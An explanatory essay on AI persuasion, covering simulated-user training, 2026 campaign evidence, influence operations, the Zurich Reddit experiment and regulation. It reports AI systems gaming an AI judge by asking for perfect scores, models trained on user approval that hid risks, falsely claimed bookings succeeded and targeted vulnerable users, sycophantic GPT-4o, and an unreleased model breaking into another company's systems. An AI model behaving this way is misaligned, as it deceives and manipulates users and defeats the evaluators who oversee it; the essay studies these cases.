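This can happen even if the simulator is very accurate on ordinary headlines. If it judges everything except the question mark perfectly, and wording alone gives click-through rates a standard deviation of 0.2 points, its scores would correlate at 0.92 with the real rates of the untrained writer's headlines. A publisher could safely use it to choose among ten of those headlines. But training changes which headlines the writer produces, and the correlation is weak evidence of how well the simulator judges headlines unlike those used to measure it.

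Developers have caught models doing this. In *OdysSim* (2026), an AI judge scored a model's social role-play, so the model learned to insert statements into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes customer-service agents that practised on a simulated user whose replies varied little. Their training scores rose faster than those of agents with a more varied partner, but they got worse at the actual task.

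### Can better simulators and occasional checks contain the errors?

The best evidence that a better simulator helps comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained writing assistants against different simulated users, then had 283 people work with the assistants. When the simulator was an ordinary model told to play a user, training raised the assistant's score against that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time.

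Another simulator had learned from the messages that real users send to chatbots. People preferred the assistant that practised with this simulator 58.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. In automatic evaluations, using a larger model as the simulator helped only if that model had learned from real users. The human data were old conversations, and nobody had to rate the new assistant's answers during training.

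Suh and colleagues studied help with writing rather than persuasion, and their first result seems to conflict with El and Zou's success using role-played customers. The two estimates, 50.6% and 56.2%, are close enough that chance could explain much of the gap. The tasks also differed. El and Zou's model wrote a single paragraph, while the assistants held conversations of several turns, which give a simulated user more chances to behave unlike a real one.

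A developer shouldn't judge a simulator by how human it sounds. Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener that keeps track of related beliefs and updates them by rule. An AI judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, about the same as real people's, while an ordinary prompted listener scored 65. It also wasn't easily persuaded by mere repetition. But when the researchers compared both listeners with real people who had started from similar beliefs, the rule-based listener's errors were only about 2% smaller.

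Penalties can remove errors that developers already know about. *OdysSim* added a detector for appeals to the judge, which cut them from 20–25% of cases to almost none. Wei and colleagues penalised their prosecutors for fabrication, coercion and other listed tactics, and their use fell by more than half. With the penalty, the prosecutors improved by only about 27%, compared with 75% or more without it. The loss may be smaller than it seems if much of the extra persuasion would have worked only on a model. But developers can't penalise an error they haven't noticed, such as a bias towards question marks.

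Tests on real people can catch those mistakes, because the developer only has to see that the predicted gain is missing. In the headline example, showing the old and new writers' headlines about 98,000 times each would give the publisher an 80% chance of detecting the predicted rise from 1.00% to 1.13%. A large site could do this in a few hours. For political leaflets, a survey that also asked for people's earlier opinions would need about 7,000 respondents to detect a one-point gain and would cost about $18,000.

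A check like this covers everything the new version writes on similar subjects, so the amount of human testing needed grows with the number of training rounds, not the number of messages. How often a developer has to check depends on how quickly training moves the messages away from what people respond to, and nobody has measured that for persuasion.

Also missing is a basic test of whether practising on simulated people makes a model more persuasive to real ones. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained a model to ask simulated people for donations, but left testing on real users to future work. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that its persuader's skill transferred to unfamiliar listeners, but those listeners were also models. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulated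 users for interactive agents more generally, acknowledges that transfer to people is untested and that different companies' models may share the same biases. A researcher could settle the question for one kind of message by training a model only on simulated voters, then comparing the versions from before and after training on real voters.

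## Do these results hold in real campaigns?

Researchers recruited nearly everyone in these experiments and paid most of them, so the AI began with their attention. But a voter who gets a text about Measure B can delete it unread. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models out-argue experts in studies, but finds no sign that this skill works outside them. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models persuaded people under ordinary conditions, somebody should have noticed by now. Tadepalli's evidence comes mainly from the 2026 US midterm elections and from influence operations, in which governments or hired firms secretly spread political messages.

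### Did AI advertising fail in the midterms?

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

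The spending estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how researchers looked for AI disclaimers, news reports and visuals that seemed AI-generated. The ads they found ranged from deepfakes to slightly improved footage, according to their Salon article *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). The total therefore includes ads with AI visuals regardless of who wrote the script. A consultant may have written and tested an ad's argument before AI generated the visuals, so the ad's success or failure is weak evidence of how persuasive an AI's own untested arguments are.

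Tadepalli also writes that campaigns acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective. Strategists told NHPR much the same, but they were giving opinions rather than measurements, and political practitioners predict the effects of messages barely better than chance. Some of the advertisements may not have been meant to persuade anyone. New York University's Center for Technology Policy thinks they are more likely to mobilise voters or raise money than to change votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026).

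Election results can't isolate the effect of AI from everything else. Republicans spent $267 million on Senate advertising of all kinds in the two weeks from 28 September, while Democrats spent $196 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Republican losses are therefore no stronger evidence against AI advertisements than against ordinary ones.

The polling error is also far too large for us to detect an effect of plausible size. At the $200 per net vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television, $187 million would buy 935,000 votes. If AI made the advertisements 50% more persuasive than ordinary ones, it would add about 470,000 votes in an election where probably more than 100 million people voted. That would shift the national margin by less than half a point, or by about 1.4 points if all the money went to races with a third of the voters. A four-point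 polling error in the other direction could easily hide either shift. Late polls would also have already included the effects of any advertisements that ran before them.

### How many voters talk to the chatbot?

A chatbot that texts voters is closer to the experiments, because the AI writes the arguments and can answer objections. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* identifies the candidate as Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot.

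In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic texting firm, said that 5–10% of people respond to texts and that 10–20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli applies the second figure to Parsi's voters, but Santalucia was describing people who reply in general. The firm's own totals also imply far fewer conversations than a 5–10% response rate would produce.

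| Sender | Sent | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, as told to KERA News | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| Vector Political, as told to CBS News | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | texts to over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

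The last row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio and concerns a state Supreme Court race. Vector's two sets of figures may differ partly because it texted some people several times and some replies ended before they became conversations.

For a chatbot, the average effect on everyone a campaign targets is roughly:

share who reply × average effect on those who reply

In the 2026 debating experiments, talking to an AI moved opinions by 12.9 pp. If 1.7% of a targeted group replied and were moved that much, the average opinion of the whole group would move by about 0.2 pp. An advertisement with an effect of 1.2 pp would match the chatbot's immediate effect if 18% of the same voters gave it their attention. If each one-point change in opinion produced a one-point change in the vote, Parsi's 400 conversations would have won about 52 votes at first, and about eight once the effect had faded to the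 1.9 pp that remained months later.

Even 0.2 pp is probably optimistic, because the campaigns' chatbots differed from the ones in the experiments. Santalucia told CBS News that Vector had trained its AI to deep canvass, which did worst of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments. Convos, another texting firm, lets its chatbots discuss only information that the campaign supplies, so they may have fewer facts to offer. The people who reply to a political text also differ from paid participants, since some already support the candidate and others want to complain.

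The published figures count conversations but don't compare the opinions of people who got a text with those of similar people who didn't, so they don't establish Tadepalli's conclusion that texting "didn't work". Parsi, Vector and Defend Our Courts were all working for Democratic or liberal candidates, so by the reasoning Tadepalli applies to the polls, the Democrats' strong finish would be evidence that AI persuasion works. That inference would be just as unsound, because 35,000 conversations at 12.9 percentage points each would yield about 4,500 votes, spread over many races.

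### Have influence operations reached anyone?

Tadepalli calls AI-assisted influence operations "hilariously ineffective", based on OpenAI's first report about them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* says that none of the five operations in that report rose above level two of the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular.

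But OpenAI had published much more worrying findings on 8 October 2026, nearly six weeks before Tadepalli's essay. It rated a Russian operation at level five, the highest rating it had ever given, and an Iranian one at level four, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026).

Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT* describes how one Russian fabrication spread. The operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, while many Poles condemn him because his movement killed Polish civilians. Polish media covered an event at one of the schools, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring Bandera's supporters from the country.

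The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes as small to medium-sized. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operators also produced batches of political comments for social media, but that OpenAI found little sign that people engaged with them.

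These cases show that operations using AI can reach real audiences. They are weak evidence that AI persuaded anyone, because people did most of the important work and the Breakout Scale doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, produced most of the original content. OpenAI found that planting stories in established media had more impact than posting from fake accounts. This supports Tadepalli's view that attention is the scarce resource, since the successful operators relied on audiences that others had already built.

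The operators also seem to have had poor feedback. Their internal reports exaggerated their success, and some operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. An organisation that rewards staff for invented results can't learn which of its messages work, even if many people see them.

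OpenAI can only report operations that used its models and that it detected. It would have no record of a group running an open model on its own computers, and the most successful covert campaigns may be the ones nobody has exposed. The lack of known successes is therefore limited evidence that such campaigns fail. It is still some evidence, because a campaign that changes many minds has to reach many people, and that is hard to hide.

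### What do experiments in real elections show?

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 randomised experiments on real campaigns, 40 from earlier research and nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. They also guess that television and online advertising have zero effect, but they have less evidence for this.

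Election results might make campaigns seem to have no effect because each side's messages cancel out the other's. This common objection doesn't apply to Kalla and Broockman's experiments, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in which group can't respond only to those who got the message.

Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters have usually heard the main arguments by election day and can rely on the candidates' party labels. Messages sent months earlier often had an effect at first, but it faded before the vote. This limit is separate from the problem of getting attention. Their own experiments tested door-to-door canvassing, which relies on face-to-face conversation, and nearly all found no effect on which candidates people supported on election day.

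Campaigns did have meaningful effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to choose. The AI's effects in Lin and colleagues' US experiments fit this pattern.

None of the 49 experiments involved a modern AI, and Kalla and Broockman allow that campaigns might develop more persuasive messages. Field evidence on AI is thin. Jiang and colleagues' Facebook trial measured ordinary users' behavior, but only their clicks. In 2025, it emerged that researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI did much better than human commenters, but the experiment caused an outcry and their university said the findings would not be published. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

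No one seems to have run a randomised trial of a persuasive chatbot on voters in an actual campaign yet. A campaign could afford one if it sent everyone the same opening text and randomised only the people who replied. Half of them would talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that only explained how to vote. With a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for earlier opinions, the campaign would need about 980 people per group to detect a lasting effect of 1.9 pp. At a reply rate of 1.7%, it would have to send about 115,000 texts, or several times more if many people ignored the final survey. Comparing everyone texted with everyone not texted would take about 3.4 million survey responses per group, because people who never replied would dilute the effect.

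### Would feedback raise replies or persuasion?

A campaign can use feedback to get more people to reply or to persuade more of those who do. Either raises the total number of people persuaded in proportion, but a higher reply rate is much easier to test for. To detect a rise from 1.7% to 2.5%, a campaign would need to send each of two opening texts to about 5,000 people, and it could have the result within about a day. Parsi's campaign sent enough messages to compare four opening texts.

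That rise would increase the chatbot's effect on the whole group from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points (pp). To gain as much by arguing better, the chatbot would have to move each person who replied by 19 pp instead of 12.9. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training in the 2025 experiments reached only 15.9 pp. A campaign with a limited budget for feedback should probably spend it on the opening text first.

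Campaigns have hardly tried using AI for the first text in a conversation. Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation told KERA News that a human writes and sends that text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. An AI could write hundreds of opening texts for a campaign to test.

A test that counts replies favors any text that gets an answer, even a misleading one. A text that said "There's a problem with your bus pass" would probably get a lot of replies, but many of the people who replied would be furious when they found out why the campaign had written. The extra people who reply to a winning text might also be harder to persuade than those who would have replied anyway. To find out, the campaign would have to measure lasting changes in opinion, which takes much longer.

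Campaigns can also use feedback to decide whom to contact. The canvassing organization that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran large experiments early in the election season to find groups of voters who responded to its message, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman's data suggest that this worked, making it one of the few reliable successes they found. But it was expensive, worked only in some elections, and required new experiments each season because the responsive groups were hard to predict.

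This is a reason to doubt that old data will make AI much more persuasive. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NHPR that consultants will use data from 2026 to aim AI-generated advertisements at individuals based on their online behaviour, and that these advertisements will become more effective over time. Records of online behaviour might help a campaign find people who will pay attention, but they are a poor guide to who can be persuaded in the next election. In the 2025 experiments, personal information added less than half a point to the AI's effect.

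### Will the gap between studies and campaigns close?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he says, and changing their view is harder still. But he cites one estimate that AI costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of generating AI arguments might suggest. If Kalla and Broockman are right about general elections, both methods would cost far more than these estimates for each vote still won on election day.

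The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a technology's effects depend on how people deploy it. They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so improving its design can't remove them. Before the 2026 midterms, they wrote that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

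Their prediction about persuasion is only that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The AI's victory over elite debaters doesn't contradict this, because people can agree with a policy without acting against their own interests. The donation experiment comes closer to testing it, since people gave away money they could have kept, but many donors would say they wanted to give. The quiz experiment is a clearer case, because wrong answers cost people money, but the human persuaders had no special training, so the prediction has not had a fair test.

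Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argues that machines could be far better than people at skills such as forecasting, because there is no particular reason evolution would have perfected them in humans. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that people can use AI to improve.

Even if Alexander is right about persuasion, a chatbot still has to get people to reply. Only 1.7% of the people Parsi's chatbot texted did. If all of them had been opponents and the chatbot had converted every one, that could have decided a close race, but no chatbot with the same reply rate could move a larger share of the people it texts, however intelligent it is.

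Some campaigners expect more from AI. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon phone voters to persuade them (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). But when an Ohio candidate tried AI calls in 2024, nearly everyone hung up within seconds, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a Democratic-aligned group, told CBS News that some people who won't talk to a canvasser at the door may be willing to talk to a chatbot. If so, chatbots could extend a campaign's reach even if few people reply.

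The gap is more likely to close where people start the conversation themselves. Someone who asks an AI assistant how to vote on Measure B has already given it their attention, so a lasting effect of 1.9 pp would apply to everyone who asked, not to 1.7% of them. Barnes's trusted assistant would have this advantage without testing any opening lines. It would still have to persuade people who could look for other advice, and Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that it would influence votes on a bus tax more than choices between two parties.

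## Who can collect this feedback, and can access be limited?

When someone asks an AI assistant about Measure B, the company that runs the assistant gets their attention and, through their replies and ratings, a record of how they reacted. A campaign has to buy both. If people's reactions make AI more persuasive, whoever can collect the most of them has an advantage.

### Who already has people's reactions?

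| Collector | What it records | Cost of one more reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | Clicks on advertisements | Almost nothing |
| Chatbot company | Ratings, choices between answers, how much people use the chatbot | Almost nothing |
| Well-funded campaign or testing firm | Opinions after seeing a message | About $2.50 |
| Small group using a paid panel | Opinions after a message or chat | $2.50 or more |

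Advertising platforms have huge numbers of reactions to ads. Each of the 7 million pairs of texts used to train AdLlama had at least 4,000 views. Showing one pair to 4,000 people through a panel that charges $2.50 per person would cost $10,000. Carroll (2024) points out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that user feedback is free for chatbot companies and that many already have plenty of it.

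Clicks and ratings don't show whether anyone was persuaded. A chatbot company could learn more by randomly giving similar users different answers and comparing what they write about the subject weeks later.

Campaigns measure opinions directly but pay for each answer. A testing firm can pool the results of many campaigns. Swayable's experiments from 2018 and 2020 had over 500,000 respondents, nearly nine times the number of conversations that trained the reward model in the 2025 persuasion experiments. But the respondents watched advertisements, so their answers would be less useful for training a chatbot.

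### What would a small group have to pay?

The reward model's 56,283 conversations would cost about $141,000 at $2.50 each, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed for a survey respondent. Measure B's supporters could not afford that, but a Senate campaign easily could, since it is less than 3% of a $5 million media budget.

The real price would probably be higher. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their conversations averaged nine minutes, and at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, $2.50 buys only seven and a half. With five more minutes for questions before and after, each conversation would cost $4.67 and the whole set about $263,000. To find out whether the changes lasted, a group would have to pay people again a month later.

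A group might also manage with far fewer conversations. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 16 points, it would need about 765 conversations per instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting the facts instruction's 2.29 percentage-point lead over the basic one. Comparing all eight instructions would take about 6,100 conversations and cost $15,000 to $29,000.

It is less clear how many feedback records a reward model needs. Jung and An's headline model did almost as well when trained on half the data, but one person's change of opinion after a chat is a much noisier record than the click rate of a headline that thousands of people saw.

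A small group can also use the published finding that the facts instruction did best, along with the code and replication materials that Hackenburg and colleagues put online. Waiting for a better model may help more than collecting data, since GPT-4o gained more from OpenAI's post-training than any model gained from the reward model.

### How can feedback train persuasion that nobody asked for?

A developer who trains a chatbot on users' approval may not intend to change anyone's mind. But if users approve more after adopting certain beliefs or taking certain actions, training will favour replies that lead to those beliefs or actions.

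Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this in an early experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

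In one setting, undecided users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Nobody had told the model to persuade anyone, but it learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip or a table for the user and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of wanting it.

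The researchers also tested whether a few users could cause this. In conversations resembling therapy, they made only 2% of users reward encouragement for things like drug use. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This got the most approval, because treating everyone the same way would have displeased one group or the other.

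This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than before. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying but discouraged people from booking instead.

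Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward bad advice, and they call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. Their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or whether a model could recognise them among real people. They do cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

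### What happened when OpenAI used its customers' ratings?

A milder problem reached real users within six months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect.

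Testing on people made the mistake more likely. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Because these tests measured what users liked, they couldn't reveal a fault that users liked. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it.

Flattery also differs from the persuasion in most experiments, where the AI argues for a position someone else chose. A flattering chatbot mostly pushes people further in the direction they already lean. OpenAI didn't report whether the update changed anyone's beliefs or actions.

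OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before releases, and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

Later evidence suggests that the difference between short-term and long-term reactions matters. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long randomised trial in which the UK AI Security Institute varied how much an AI tried to form a relationship with each of 3,500 people. People sought more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A company that trained its model to increase use would count the extra use as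 a success despite the lack of lasting benefit.

OpenAI has also changed its stated aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that human agency is one of the five main values in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under the spec, models should help people make their own decisions, but OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't yet fully meet the new standard.

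### What did the Zurich researchers collect without consent?

The Reddit experiment that caused an outcry in 2025 took place on r/changemyview. People there post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it, so the forum is a free public record of successful persuasion.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI reply to 1,061 posts. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), analyses the 478 posts that were still online afterwards. For each post, the AI wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament.

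| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with guesses about the poster's age, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The AI that had learned from past reactions did only about half as well as the two versions that hadn't. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 5–14% for the trained AI and 12–23% for the AI with only the post. The gap may also partly reflect the models used, because the trained version used only GPT-4o while the others also used Claude and Llama. But the result is consistent with the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which copying successful conversations added little. Most of the winning comments probably came from people, so the training may have made the AI argue more like them.

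The researchers didn't randomly assign people to write the human comments, so the AI's lead over them is less certain. Still, the AI given only the post had a higher success rate than about 96% of experienced commenters who had earned at least 30 deltas.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Some of the AI accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that users had given informed consent.

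The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging". According to Swissinfo, it recommended informing participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules, but the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands.

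### Would limits on feedback still help?

Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants about risks even when the risks are low. A binding consent rule of this kind would have prevented the Zurich experiment as it was run. The ethics committee now plans stricter reviews, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

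But consent rules don't prevent anyone from collecting reactions, because paid participants readily agree. Everyone in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments gave informed consent, and their conversations were enough to train a reward model. Consent rules are worthwhile because they protect people from covert experiments, but they can't stop anyone from using an untested message.

**Checks on mass testing.** Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated detection. During the experiment, users never raised suspicions that AI had written the comments, according to the researchers' draft. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* criticizes the fact that protection still depends on volunteers.

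Advertising platforms could limit how many versions of a message an advertiser may test, but a campaign could then run its tests on a paid panel. Limiting how many accounts someone can run, or how many strangers they can message, would hinder automated persuasion more, because a campaign has to reach people whether or not it has tested its messages.

AI companies could keep records of persuasion private and refuse to train models on them for customers. OpenAI, for example, could have refused to train the reward model in the 2025 experiments.

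Those experiments also show how much persuasion would remain if a restriction worked perfectly. Without the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B kept 66% of its effect, and GPT-4.5 kept 89% in the last experiment. Restrictions would come too late for data that are already public, such as Reddit's deltas and Upworthy's headline tests.

### Do the rules cover persuasion itself?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates manipulation whether or not anyone tested the messages on people. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Systems intended to influence how people vote fall into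 a separate high-risk category, with requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

In Europe, a Measure B chatbot that gave accurate facts would probably be legal but high-risk. The law is harder to apply to a chatbot that has learned from people's ratings to manipulate them. Its ban on manipulation covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, but it's unclear when a technique that nobody chose counts as "purposefully" manipulative. Regulators would also struggle to catch a group that secretly ran an open model on its own computers.

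OpenAI used to assess its models' persuasiveness as part of its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It dropped these assessments in April 2025, by which time recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

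OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning are still useful if untested messages persuade, because they apply to every message, tested or not. But they cover only OpenAI's models, and they work only if the company notices the misuse. OpenAI also needs to test regularly how persuasive its models are. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than an older version, and without such tests OpenAI could unknowingly release another update like it.

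In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists changes concerning monitoring, security and training, so there is no sign yet that persuasion will return to the framework.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It set a capability threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the threshold exploratory and describes nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. A model's success at manipulating people on one subject didn't predict its success on another. Developers may therefore need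 repeated human feedback to measure the risk of manipulation, even if the AI doesn't need it to persuade.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning the risk that somebody uses the model to cause harm. A chatbot that learned from people's approval to manipulate them might not count. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

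A threshold based on what a model can do still makes sense if messages can persuade people without being tested first. But Google DeepMind may consider, when deciding whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, one company's release of a highly manipulative model would make it easier for the others to release theirs.
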